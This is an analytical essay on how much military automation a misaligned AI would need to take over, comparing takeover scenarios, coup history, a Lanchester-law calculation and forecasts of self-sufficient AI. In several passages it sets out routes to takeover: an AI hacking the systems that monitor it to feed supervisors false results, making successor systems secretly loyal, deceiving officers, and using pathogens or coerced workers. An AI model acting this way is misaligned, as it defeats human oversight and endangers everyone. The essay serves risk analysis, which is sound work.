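After the release, U3 relies on people. It has hidden bases on every major continent, stocked with excavators, manufacturing machines, AI hardware and a lot of military equipment. It has vaccinated members of criminal groups and cults or sent them protective suits, and they work at the bases under constant surveillance, making radios, cameras, vaccines and more suits. Russia surrenders in return for vaccines and resistant crops. The United States and China fire nuclear missiles at Russian cities and their last conventional missiles at U3's bases, many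 of which are decoys. The national armies can no longer find experts to repair their equipment, while U3 makes more missiles, drones and armed robots every day. By January 2027, 3% of humanity is alive. Human soldiers working for U3 drive through the empty towns and collect survivors. Robots don't outnumber human labourers until 2031, when U3 no longer needs its allies.

In Clymer's scenario, the armies that exist when U3 attacks need almost no automation for the takeover to succeed. But U3 needs factories and armed helpers soon afterwards, and this is the least believable part of the story. Somebody has to buy, ship and install heavy machinery and weapons on every continent within months without making customs officers or satellite analysts suspicious. Clymer hides the bases under large canopies, which is a rather weak explanation, especially when U3 has just provoked a war that would put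 every intelligence service on alert.

A commenter on Clymer's story also objected that the surviving 3% of humanity could not maintain all the industry the AI requires. That is still about 250 million people, and U3 can tell them what to do, so a shortage of workers would not be the main problem. Finding and feeding them would be harder, and replacing worn-out chips would be harder still. Clymer gives U3 a stock of AI hardware but doesn't explain where new chips come from.

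### Rivalry as a reason to hand over weapons

In both stories, fear of a rival country leads people to do much of what the AI needs for a takeover. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, argued from the same fear in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long series of essays. He thought that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could give a country a military advantage as decisive as the American-led coalition's over Iraq in 1991, and that the United States and its allies had to build it first. He expected armed forces to adopt AI within a few years, because a country that refused would be at the mercy of those that adopted it. He also doubted that promises to keep a human in the loop would last.

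Aschenbrenner tells no takeover story, but he thought that whoever controlled a superintelligence could quite possibly seize power from forces without one, even if they had no robots to use. The AI could hack military systems, win over generals, or pay somebody to make a biological weapon. He was writing about people who control an AI, but an AI with goals of its own could use the same means, so it is fairly safe to infer that he thinks a misaligned AI wouldn't need automated armies either. He also goes beyond the older arguments by giving a reason to expect countries to automate their armies whether or not an AI needs them to.

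Robots arrive before superintelligence in *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025), by romeo of the AI 2027 team. In early 2032, China has about 200 million robots and is building 100 million more a year, at roughly $2,000 each. The United States has 40 million, each costing five times as much. About a tenth of the robots in both countries are in homes. The rest work in industry and construction, mostly on low-skill tasks.

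The story then splits into two branches. In one, an American company trains a superintelligence to love humans and releases it to the public in 2033. It transforms the world within months, then gradually loses interest in people and spreads into space. About a century later it comes back and consumes the Earth. There is no war, and romeo doesn't describe who or what is running the armed forces when people lose control. The 40 million American robots could be useful to such an AI, but it seems to gain its position because people welcome what it does for them.

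In the other branch, progress is slower. At a summit in late 2033, the United States and China agree not to deploy military AI without a human in the loop. Both secretly break the agreement, and each knows from its spies that the other is doing the same, which romeo calls "a very stupid situation". China is the first to build a superintelligence, in 2035, and the United States attacks Chinese data centres with drones and military robots it has smuggled into the country. China's leaders respond by giving their AI control of nearly a billion robots. The number of robots and drones then doubles every month, and the AI builds an air defence that can stop intercontinental missiles. The United States threatens further strikes but surrenders after seeing the air defence.

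China's superintelligence does what its makers want, so this is not a takeover by a misaligned AI. romeo warns against concluding that China would be better at keeping control. The difference is that the American AI improves so fast that there is little time to make it safe. But the Chinese branch shows how a misaligned AI might get an army without hacking anything, if a frightened government gave it one. Agent-5 gets its weapons in much the same way. The main difference is that China already owns an enormous number of robots when its superintelligence arrives.

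These robot figures are rough. In a note on the story, romeo later revised the gap between the two countries from China having five times as many robots to China having four to ten times as many. In the story, companies rely on AI-generated video worlds for the data to train robots. In another note, romeo now thinks it more plausible that they will build other kinds of simulation, pay people to do physical tasks while wearing cameras and sensors, or fill warehouses with robots that practise.

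### The five functions side by side

The table gives the state of each function when the AI wins or, in Clymer's story, when it attacks. "Stated" means the writer describes it, and "inferred" means it follows from the rest of the plot. The table omits Aschenbrenner, whose work has no plot, and the American branch of the 2032 story, which contains too little about armed forces to fill a column.

| Function | AI 2027, race ending, mid-2030 | Clymer, mid-2026 | romeo, Chinese branch, late 2035 |
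|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Drones kill the survivors (stated); machines operate most other weapons (inferred) | People operate national forces (inferred); U3 has hidden military equipment (stated) | The AI directs drones and missile defences (stated) |
| Command | AI, after commanders accept taking humans out of the loop in 2028 (stated) | People, whom U3 deceives with a forged order (stated) | AI, after leaders give it control (stated) |
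| Supply and maintenance | Robots (inferred) | People (inferred) | Robots (inferred) |
| Manufacturing | A robot economy that enlarges itself (stated) | People with some machines; robots outnumber workers only in 2031 (stated) | Nearly a billion robots, doubling monthly (stated) |
| Control of ground and people | Drones; almost nobody is left to control (stated) | Human soldiers collect the survivors (stated) | An AI police force afterwards (stated) |
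| Automation threshold | A "sufficient number" of robots, with no figure (stated) | Close to none (inferred) | An industrial base that enlarges itself is enough; whether less would do is unclear (inferred) |

The entries for supply are all inferences, because none of these writers says much about who loads, fuels and repairs the weapons. Clymer comes closest, since in his scenario the old armies run out of people who can fix their equipment. The omission is serious because an army of drones could not fight for long if nobody could recharge them.

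No robot army in these scenarios defeats an intact human army in the field. In Clymer's story, the human armies exhaust their missiles on each other before disease kills most of the soldiers. Consensus-1 doesn't fight anybody until nearly everyone is dead. In a summary at the top of the 2032 story, romeo mentions a war of drones and robots that China wins, but in the story the two countries sabotage each other and the United States gives up before a full-scale war. These writers evidently find it easier to imagine an AI winning by deception, disease or intimidation than by battle, so the quality of today's fighting robots matters less to their scenarios than one might expect.

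Several of the writers cite the Spanish conquest of the Americas as a precedent. Aschenbrenner uses Cortés, who conquered the Aztec empire with about 500 Spaniards, to show what superior technology and cunning can do. Clymer compares the United States and China to native peoples whom the Spanish turned against each other. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's notes, American defence officials worry less about a rogue AI acting alone than about one allied with a foreign enemy. They compare this to Cortés's escape from the Aztec capital, which he later destroyed with an army of mostly local people.

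That last version is the most accurate, and it fits Clymer's story better than the ending of AI 2027. Cortés did not need enough Spaniards to garrison Mexico, because he had allies with their own reasons to fight. An AI could use human soldiers in place of robots, and then the degree of automation would matter less than how many people worked for it, knowingly or not. The comparison is imperfect because Cortés was there in person with armed men, and his allies could see what they were getting. A bodiless AI would have to win its allies' trust through screens and payments, or threaten them as U3 does.

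If Clymer is right, the world may already have enough robots. His figure implies that about 8,000 would be enough, and romeo estimates that companies built 2,000 to 3,000 humanoid robots in 2024 and would build 10,000 to 20,000 in 2025. China also had more than two million industrial robots in 2024. In that case, the lack of an AI with U3's abilities protects people more than their armies' reliance on human labour does.

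### How far a story can serve as evidence

Writing a scenario can expose gaps in a general argument because the author has to say what happens next. For a takeover, that includes how a superintelligence decides whether to attack while people can still turn it off. Kokotajlo and his co-authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played through possible events, and got comments from over 100 people. They say this made their work much more concrete than most discussions of the subject. Agent-5's reasoning in December 2027 is useful for this question because it identifies what an AI without robots would have to fear.

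A detailed story is very unlikely to come true as written, because each added detail might not happen. romeo describes a sensible test for scenario writers, which a story passes if a critic can't suggest a change that makes it more plausible without making it less specific. No equally detailed story then seems more likely to its author, but the story may still be unlikely. romeo also admits that the endings are weak and mostly a matter of intuition.

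The writers also have to guess the strategy of something smarter than they are, and Clymer admits that his guesses are "probably wildly off". If Yudkowsky is right that a smarter mind would find a better route, a real superintelligence would probably need fewer robots than the stories give it. But it could just as well need more. In Clymer's story, the pathogens work, the officer believes the voice, and nobody finds the bases, but a real AI might fail at any of these.

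The agreement between the stories should not count for much either. Clymer thanks Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who both worked on AI 2027, for conversations that inspired his story, while romeo helped to write AI 2027 and quotes Kokotajlo's comments on the new endings. It is not surprising, then, that the stories share a race between the United States and China and an AI that is good at deceiving officials. Their disagreement about robots is more informative, because it persisted even though the writers had discussed these subjects with each other.

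The biggest gap is that none of these scenarios includes an AI that attacks too early and loses. A scenario in which the AI wins shows only that its robots, allies and weapons were enough in that plot. To find the threshold, one would also want a scenario in which Agent-5 attempts its coup in December 2027, while people still run the army, the power stations and the nuclear weapons, and fails for reasons the scenario spells out.

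## Could an AI win with only part of an army automated?

An AI might win with a small part of an army if the rest did nothing. Coups often succeed this way. They are the closest thing to a real test of the idea, since plotters rarely command more than a fraction of the armed forces. Over 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies this history to AI. It mainly considers how a president, a general or the head of an AI company could use AI to seize power. It covers misaligned AI only in a short passage, in which someone stages a coup with AI systems that merely seem loyal, and the systems later take power for themselves. Davidson and his co-authors therefore state roughly how much automation human plotters would need, but readers have to infer the threshold for a misaligned AI.

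### How small can the winning force be?

Forethought argues that the danger of a coup would begin well before the whole military was automated, since coups have succeeded with "just a few battalions" when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Today, a general who wants to overthrow a government has to persuade soldiers to help, and in established democracies they almost always refuse. Robots that could fully replace soldiers would remove this obstacle, because their makers could build them to obey one person.

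Some plotters had far fewer troops than that. About 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 deposed Christophe Soglo in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. These coups show how few people can seize a capital when nobody resists, but they are little evidence of how many could defeat an army. The other troops may have feared a bloodbath, or not understood what was happening until it was over. Gabon is also a weaker precedent because French troops put M'Ba back in office within days.

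In episode 46 of his podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) objected to Davidson that a third of an army ought to lose to the other two thirds. Davidson agreed that it would if the two thirds all knew that they were on the same side, but often they don't. He relied on *Seizing Power* by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that a coup depends on convincing soldiers that it has already succeeded. Soldiers don't want to fight their compatriots, so they want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize the radio station and announce that the senior generals support them, or they gather the generals in a room and tell them that everyone has agreed. Each officer who keeps quiet makes the claim more believable to the others.

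Davidson thought a tenth of the army could win like this, even against troops who preferred the old government. Similarly, if 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10% could win.

Singh's theory fits a misaligned AI less well. Soldiers side with the likely winner because they expect to live under the next government, and officers have much less reason to accept an AI that might kill them than a general they know. So the AI would probably have to hide behind a human figurehead, or win before officers learned that it was giving the orders.

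### A calculation with Lanchester's square law

Lanchester's square law gives a rough estimate of how much difference it makes if the rest of the army fights. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised it during the First World War to describe battles in which every unit can fire at any enemy unit, so each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still shooting. The calculation below is only an illustration and does not come from any of the analysts discussed here.

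Let f be the share of the armed forces that the AI controls, and suppose the rest, 1 − f, fight against it. Let q be the effectiveness of one AI unit relative to one opposing unit. A unit can be more effective because it destroys enemies faster or because it is harder to destroy, and the two advantages multiply. A drone that hits twice as often as an opposing unit and is half as easy to hit has a q of 4.

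Call the two forces A (the AI's) and H (the humans'). In each short interval, A shrinks in proportion to H, and H shrinks in proportion to q × A. It follows that q × A² − H² stays the same throughout the battle. If it is positive at the start, the AI still has units left when its opponents have none. The AI therefore wins if q × f² is greater than (1 − f)². Taking square roots and rearranging gives

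f > 1 / (1 + √q).

Numbers are squared because each additional unit adds firepower and also spreads the enemy's fire over one more target. Effectiveness is not squared, so doubling the number of units has the same effect as making each unit four times as effective. If the AI's units are only as effective as the others, it needs more than half of the forces. If they are four times as effective, it needs a third, and if they are 100 times as effective, it needs about 9%.

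If only a share s of the opposing units fights and the rest stay in their barracks, the condition becomes f > s / (s + √q).

| Effectiveness of the AI's units (q) | All other units fight | Half of them fight | One in ten fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 9% |
| 4 | 33% | 20% | 5% |
| 100 | 9% | 5% | 1% |

Keeping nine out of ten opposing units out of the battle helps the AI as much as making its own units 100 times as effective. It may be much easier, because a hacker who cannot drive a tank remotely might still be able to cut its radio or immobilise it. Davidson's example also fits the formula. An automated tenth of the army that was no better than the rest would win if fewer than one in nine of the others fought.

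Real wars differ from this model in ways that could help either side. An army spread over a continent never fights all at once, and an AI that attacked everywhere at the same time might beat it piece by piece. If the opposing units arrived in two equal waves, the threshold for q = 1 would fall from 50% to 41%. Quality matters more when units fight one against one or fire blindly into an area. Lanchester's linear law, which describes such fighting, gives a threshold of 1 / (1 + q), or 20% for q = 4.

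However, q varies with the task and changes as opponents adapt. A drone that is very good at finding tanks in open country may be useless for clearing an apartment block, and opponents learn to jam it or shoot it down. The model also treats a drone and a submarine as interchangeable units and assumes both sides fight to the last unit, although most armies retreat or surrender much earlier. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts, but they do show why there is no single share of the army at which automation becomes dangerous.

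### How an AI could get its share

Forethought describes four ways a plotter could acquire a robot force. The first is a flawed command structure, in which the military's AI systems obey the head of state even when the order is illegal. An AI has no legal authority of its own, but it could deceive someone who does. Davidson told Filan that a president who believed an AI was loyal might hand it the robot army and stage a coup, which would lay the groundwork for the AI to take over.

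Secret loyalty is a more worrying route for a misaligned AI. In Forethought's scenario, the head of an AI company orders its AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty on, until the armed forces buy weapons that the compromised systems designed. A misaligned AI doing the same work could make its successors loyal to itself without being ordered to, so there would be no human conspirator who might reveal the secret.

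A misaligned AI could use hacking in almost the same way as a human attacker. Forethought gives a reason why an attacker might be able to break into enough weapons at once, though this seems implausible. If one company's AIs are much better than everyone else's, they may design most military systems and, in a hurry, reuse the same software across them. A few flaws could then give an attacker access to most of the automated force. The attacker could turn some weapons on the government and disable others, which would raise f and lower s. Davidson and his co-authors think today's autonomous systems are too few and too limited for this to work.

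The fourth path requires no automation in the existing armed forces. In one example, a company automates its own workforce, builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots, and uses them to make an army of tiny drones when the government tries to break it up. The company's power comes from its industrial capacity, so a misaligned AI that ran the factories could do the same.

### Machines that disobey together

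A tenth of an army is dangerous only if it acts as a unit, which is hard for people to arrange but might be easy for AI systems with the same origin. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 podcast interview, Patel asked the researcher Carl Shulman how misaligned AIs could take over. Shulman, like Karnofsky, worried that AIs would side with each other, and he pointed out that many safety schemes rely on one AI to police the others.

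Shulman thought the decisive step in a takeover would come long before any fighting, when an AI broke into the computers running the software people use to monitor and train it. It could then show its supervisors whatever they hoped to see. They would go on building robots and weapons, partly for fear of rival countries, and discover the deception only when their "largely automated military" disobeyed an order. That phrase suggests a threshold much higher than a few automated battalions, but he was describing an AI that can wait. An AI that moved earlier would have to rely on hacking, hired criminals or biological weapons because, as he told Patel, nobody could build a nation-scale army with tens of billions in stolen money.

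Shulman also expected AIs to bargain with human factions at least as skilfully as effective politicians. Patel's summary of the interview mentions offers of technology to countries that cooperate, and threats of mutual destruction with biological weapons. In the calculation, a general who accepts such an offer adds to f, and a general who stays out of the fight because of a threat reduces s. An AI that bargains well might therefore need fewer robots.

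The AIs may not have to conspire, and no single AI has to control most of an army. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a "correlated automation failure", in which a shock such as a war or a cyberattack makes a few automated systems misbehave, and the disruption sets off more failures until people cannot recover. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) also allows for many separate systems. One of its premises, as *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates it, is that the power-seeking of misaligned AIs will disempower humanity "in aggregate".

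Carlsmith's premises concern what AIs can do and what they seek, and they do not include an automated army. The AIs must outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as military strategy, scientific research, engineering or persuasion. He therefore probably does not think a takeover requires any particular degree of military automation.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, seems to set the threshold just as low. His 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes an imaginary country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He thinks such a country would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world by force or influence if it chose to. He answers the objection that AIs have no bodies much as Karnofsky did, citing self-driving cars as an example of robots that AIs could take over.

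Amodei's example of self-driving cars suggests that f should probably include some civilian machines. Cars are poor weapons, but several thousand could block the roads that loyal troops needed, which would reduce s. Amodei doesn't think AIs will inevitably, or even probably, attempt a takeover. He thinks the usual argument that they will seek power relies on a vague story about incentives, which isn't proof.

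### Would the safeguards against coups also stop an AI?

Forethought wants to prevent any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. Junior officers could each command a small group of weapons, so that a general would have to give orders through them, or orders to a large group could require several people's approval. These measures would constrain a president more than an AI, which could forge the approvals or ignore the orders. Dividing the weapons might still help if the groups ran on separate networks, because a hacker would then gain fewer weapons from each break-in.

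Several companies should also supply the weapons, so that no one supplier's share would be enough for a coup. The calculation gives a rough idea of how many that would take. With five equal suppliers, a misaligned AI that had corrupted one of them would control 20% of the force. If its weapons had a q of 4, that share would be too small to win if everyone else fought, but right at the threshold if only half of them did. Forethought adds that the suppliers must not all design their weapons with the same company's AI, because that AI could then corrupt all of them. Different companies' AIs could also be misaligned in similar ways and cooperate, which is what worries Shulman.

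Another proposal is to train military AI to obey the law, and perhaps never to fire on citizens at home. This is the weakest safeguard against a misaligned AI, because it assumes that the training worked. Forethought suggests a much better one, a remote off-switch that people control and that does not depend on the AI's neural network behaving as intended. But whoever captures the switch can shut down the weapons still under human control, so an army would have to guard it as carefully as the weapons.

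### What the rest of the world could do

A coup leader needs to defeat only one government, while an AI that wants lasting control over humanity has to deal with all of them. Suppose it captured every unit in a country with a quarter of the world's military strength. If all the other countries fought it together, its units would have to be more than nine times as effective as theirs. But they might not fight together, and some might prefer to make a deal. Forethought also argues that very rapid AI development could make one country so dominant that whoever seized it could effectively control the rest of the world. That is plausible if the country is years ahead of its rivals, but much less so if it is only a few months ahead.

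Nuclear weapons are a stronger objection, because a few of them could destroy the data centres and power stations that an AI depends on, however many drones it had. Capturing drones would not give the AI control of a submarine whose crew launches the missiles by hand. But a government would hesitate to bomb its own territory, especially while it was unsure whether it faced a takeover or a malfunction. A foreign government would be less reluctant to bomb that territory, but would have to consider whether the AI could retaliate.

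People might be able to shut the AI down without nuclear weapons. Karnofsky saw the servers as a weak point, and Shulman told Patel that they would remain vulnerable until the AI had something robust that didn't depend on humans, or until it controlled human society. Secrecy would no longer protect the AI once fighting began, so an AI with a tenth of an army would have to use some of it to guard buildings and power lines, leaving less for attacks.

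Even if the AI survived the first days, it would still need people to charge, load and repair its weapons, and to keep the rest of the country running. Davidson told Filan about a military regime in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic government because too much of society refused to cooperate. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who refuse. Until AI can do that, one that has won with part of an army would depend on people's cooperation much as Ghana's officers did.

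## Must an AI be able to run the whole war economy without people?

Some writers think a misaligned AI would not attack while it still needed people. In the strictest version of this view, machines must first run the entire war economy, including the weapons, the factories that make them, and the mines and power stations that supply those factories. The AI in AI 2027 waits in this way. Ajeya Cotra has tried hardest to define how much automation would be enough.

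### Cotra's test

Cotra's test in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) is whether an AI population could keep copying itself if every human died. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested a similar definition of AGI in 2025. Cotra's test also requires the necessary robots to be in place already.

The AIs would first have to keep themselves running, using robots to repair and eventually replace the chips, power lines and buildings. Then they would have to multiply. Cotra thinks they might begin by compressing themselves into smaller models, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Once those savings ran out, they would need the whole supply chain from the quartz mine to the chip factory. As they grew, they would have to find new materials and sources of power, cope with the heat and pollution from their industry, and protect themselves against rare disasters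 such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra expects this to require science far beyond what people know now.

A war economy needs much less than Cotra's test requires in some ways and more in others. An AI trying to win a five-year war could ignore the eventual exhaustion of its quartz mines, but it would need explosives and missiles, which the test does not require.

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not will within ten. If a plague killed everybody in early 2036, she writes, the AIs could probably go on growing for centuries. She told 80,000 Hours that she expects AI to outdo the best human experts at every task that can be done remotely on a computer, probably in the early 2030s. She expects AI to then use human physical labour to build robots for itself, and perhaps a year or two later those robots will be able to do all the work of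 making more AIs. She expects this whether or not the AIs have taken over by then.

She also expects a period in which people still do odd jobs throughout the industry and nobody knows how replaceable they are. Self-sufficiency would be hard to use as a warning sign during this period, because neither governments nor the AIs could be sure whether the AIs had reached it.

Cotra thinks it plausible that AIs could take over the world and keep robust control of it while still depending on people for important physical tasks. She chose self-sufficiency as a milestone because it is fairly clear what it would mean for AIs to survive without us, whereas people disagree about what counts as a takeover. Self-sufficiency also bears directly on the fear that AI will kill everyone, because AIs that did so before they were self-sufficient would destroy themselves too.

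### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defined three milestones that any sector of the economy could pass on the way to full automation. To compare them, let F be the sector's output when people and machines work together, H the output of people without the AIs, and M the output of the machines without people.

A sector reaches adequacy when M first rises above zero. It reaches parity when removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people would. Removing the AIs reduces output by F − H and removing the people reduces it by F − M, so parity means that M is greater than H. Supremacy means that M is greater than F, so output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a human partner only slows a good chess program down.

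Cotra believes M is still zero in every major sector. If nobody did farm work, combine harvesters would stand idle and everyone would starve. Yields would probably fall by well over 90% if farmers gave up their machines, and the last column of the table uses a rounded version of that figure.

| Stage | Condition | Output of machines alone, if people and machines together make 100 and people alone make 10 |
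|---|---|---|
| Every major sector today | M = 0 | 0 |
| Adequacy | M > 0 | Anything above 0 |
| Parity | M > H | More than 10 |
| Supremacy | M > F | More than 100 |

Parity can therefore come early in a sector where people can produce little without machines. In the farming example, it comes when the machines can manage barely a tenth of normal output by themselves. Cotra had previously defined the full automation of AI research as the point where the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its speed. She describes that as somewhat beyond parity, which fits a field where people without AI could still do much of the work.

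She applies the milestones to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, chip factories and their suppliers, power plants and everything else that AIs run on. She would not be totally shocked if research had already reached adequacy, and she expects it within a couple of years. Parity might take another couple of years and supremacy one more. She thinks AIs could by then learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need, and that production would catch up mainly as companies installed AI in enough places and built enough robots.

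Cotra says that it would be "trivial" for AI systems to take over the world once they reach supremacy in AI production. She reasons that making AI hardware involves such a wide range of physical work that machines able to do it better without people would also beat people at any physical contest with a measurable result, including blowing something up. By that point, she writes, every country would rely wholly on an entirely automated military. This is the highest automation threshold that any of these analysts has stated, but it is a threshold for an easy takeover, and a riskier one could be possible long before that.

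The claim about armies is also a forecast of what governments will do, and it does not follow from the definition of supremacy. A country could keep its soldiers for years after robots became better at fighting, out of caution or because voters insisted. It would probably lose a war against a country that had switched to robots, but a misaligned AI could not simply order its army to turn against it.

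Parity may matter more than supremacy in a long war. If the AIs and the people went to war and each side kept the same equipment, the AIs would produce M and the people H. After parity, the AIs would therefore make more weapons than their opponents, even if both sides made far fewer than they had together. In practice the two sides would not have the same equipment, and the people might have other AIs loyal to them. Whoever held the chip factories on the first day might well outproduce the other side regardless of parity.

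Adequacy, however, would help little in a war and might not even be enough for self-sufficiency. Suppose chips last five years on average and machines alone can replace only 1% of the original stock each year. The stock would shrink to 5% of its original size, where losses would match production. The AI population could last at that size only if the remaining AIs could still run every mine and factory they needed.

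### Lee's objections

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, thinks Cotra's forecast is far too early. When they debated it in Asterisk, he put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%, and the chance that it never happens at 10–20%. His median estimate was 50 years.

Lee's main evidence is how slowly simpler robots have spread. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that carry lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee couldn't say exactly why, though he suspects thin profit margins and the work of making the robots reliable and easy to repair. Waymo's driverless taxis already work, but the company will need years to build enough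 cars and get permission to run them. Lee doesn't think a humanoid prototype as good as a human body exists yet, and he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from that prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots.

Cotra replied that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and that poor software is the main reason they aren't very useful. If so, better AI would quickly make the existing robots useful. Lee conceded that the cognitive abilities might well arrive within ten years, so they disagreed mostly about the physical robots.

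Lee's first doubt is about robots' hands. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot because it is mostly physics, but picking something up without crushing it takes the right amount of force, and human hands are full of touch sensors that help with this. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that engineers don't have sensors that could record what a hand feels, so there is no good data to train robots on. Others answer that robots could use different senses, much as some self-driving cars make up for weak cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Lee granted that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most jobs if somebody redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

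Repair is the more serious problem. A robot prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and breaks after a few days is very different from a human body, which can work for decades. Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed that the robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee thought manufacturing would then be predictable, but repairs would not.

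If production started at 10,000 robots a year and doubled annually, it would reach about 10 million a year after ten years. That would be enough for Cotra, who thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, but well short of Lee's 100 million or more. The number of working robots also depends on how long they last. Ten million a year would maintain 50 million robots if each lasted five years, but only about 200,000 if each broke beyond repair after a week. I would therefore take Lee's point about elbow motors more seriously than his point about hands, because bad hands limit which jobs a robot can do, but a short working life leaves fewer robots for every job.

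Lee's other objection was that workers have tacit knowledge that nobody has written down. He asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra answered that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating chip production would be so profitable, and that a generally capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubted it would be that profitable, since routine work inside chip factories is probably automated already and a factory without people might not run much faster. Cotra and Collier replied that the profit would come from building more factories, which a shortage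 of trained workers holds back.

Collier also pointed out that the thousands of suppliers behind a chip factory have less reason to automate than the factory does. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over those jobs at roughly the same time, just as language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions together. That is plausible for jobs a robot can practise with little expense or damage, but less so for jobs like mining, where mistakes do more harm than a language model's mistakes in an essay.

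Cotra and Lee both left open a route that avoids humanoid robots. Cotra thinks a superintelligent AI might direct laboratory work that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee agreed that a smart enough AI would probably find a way, but thought it could take decades. He compared the problem to flight, where engineers can build airliners but nothing like a bird that lands on a branch.

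Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people who expect slow change usually think predictions of fast change are wrong because they always leave out some bottleneck. She considers this a reasonable position, though it makes people less interested in the details of how an AI could build robots. Lee engaged with those details, and his examples are good evidence about how fast robots spread when people do the engineering. They are weaker evidence about what happens once AI does the engineering, which is the case Cotra is forecasting.

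### People with earpieces

An AI might not need robots if enough people followed its instructions. Cotra asked Lee about a weaker milestone, in which a thousand unskilled people, wearing head cameras and taking instructions through earpieces, keep an AI population going. Lee agreed that this could become possible a decade or more before robots could replace people entirely, but thought it would take tens of millions of workers. Cotra said she meant thousands of people alongside millions of robots. Lee still thought that was too few people, but wasn't sure whether the right number was in the millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

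Lee's reason was that the work is spread across many places. Somebody has to climb telephone poles and move through crawl spaces to connect cables, and if a machine gets stuck at a mine in Chile, someone has to be there. Robots might do 99% of the work at each site, but the last 1% would still need a person at thousands of sites. Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI population, and Lee agreed. They disagree about how quickly that number will fall.

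The number of people the AIs need also determines what sort of takeover is possible. Cotra said that once they need only thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors becomes a serious danger. An AI could hide and feed a group that size. Tens of millions of workers spread across several continents would be impossible to hide, so an AI that needed them would have to control governments, or at least large territories, and keep ordinary life going there.

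Lee hoped people would refuse to live like this, but they might not know who they were working for. A reader of Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, pointed out that Amazon warehouse workers already follow a computer's instructions on what to pack, so a rogue AI that controlled the software could ship goods anywhere without their noticing. Lee found this interesting but couldn't see how an AI would get from there to taking over the world.

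He objected similarly to Karnofsky's argument, writing that an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers still couldn't secretly build a first-rate military. Large factories need permits, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive. Recruits would work out what they were building, and some would tell the government. An empty Pacific island would need a port and an airport first, and the deliveries would attract attention. Many small workshops could produce rifles, but a world war also requires bigger weapons.

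This is a strong argument against a secret war economy, but it doesn't apply to an open one that a government has asked for, as in AI 2027. Lee accepts this. He thinks people would be in trouble if they put a hostile AI in charge of everything, and he wants to keep AI away from weapons and key infrastructure. His 50-year median doesn't mean people are safe for 50 years, because they could hand over the weapons long before robots could run the mines.

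### RAND's study of extinction

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, also concluded that an AI would have to manage without people, but only if it meant to kill all of them. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team started with the hypothesis that no scenario could show AI to be conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for exceptions in nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the climate. They didn't count the collapse of society as extinction if some people survived.

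Killing everyone would be very hard. Vermeer notes that a disease with a death rate of 99.99% would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Vermeer's team thought that even using all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A combination of diseases might come close to killing everyone, but the AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of very strong greenhouse gases, however, could make the planet uninhabitable.

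Vermeer lists four things the AI would need: the goal of human extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing, and, in the RAND report's words, "the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers" (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025). Without that last ability, an AI might use drones to spray a virus, but once enough people had died, the infrastructure it runs on would almost certainly shut down, and it could not hunt for the survivors.

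The self-sufficiency requirement fits disease better than it fits greenhouse gases. The Sociable lists only three minimum capabilities for the gases: organising large-scale chemical production, hiding it, and wanting extinction. Such gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so they could keep heating the planet long after the AI stopped running. An AI that didn't mind being destroyed might therefore kill everyone with the help of chemical workers who didn't know what their work was for. Such indifference is unlikely but not impossible, since most goals would give an AI a reason to keep itself running. So even extinction strictly requires self-sufficiency only when the AI wants to outlive us.

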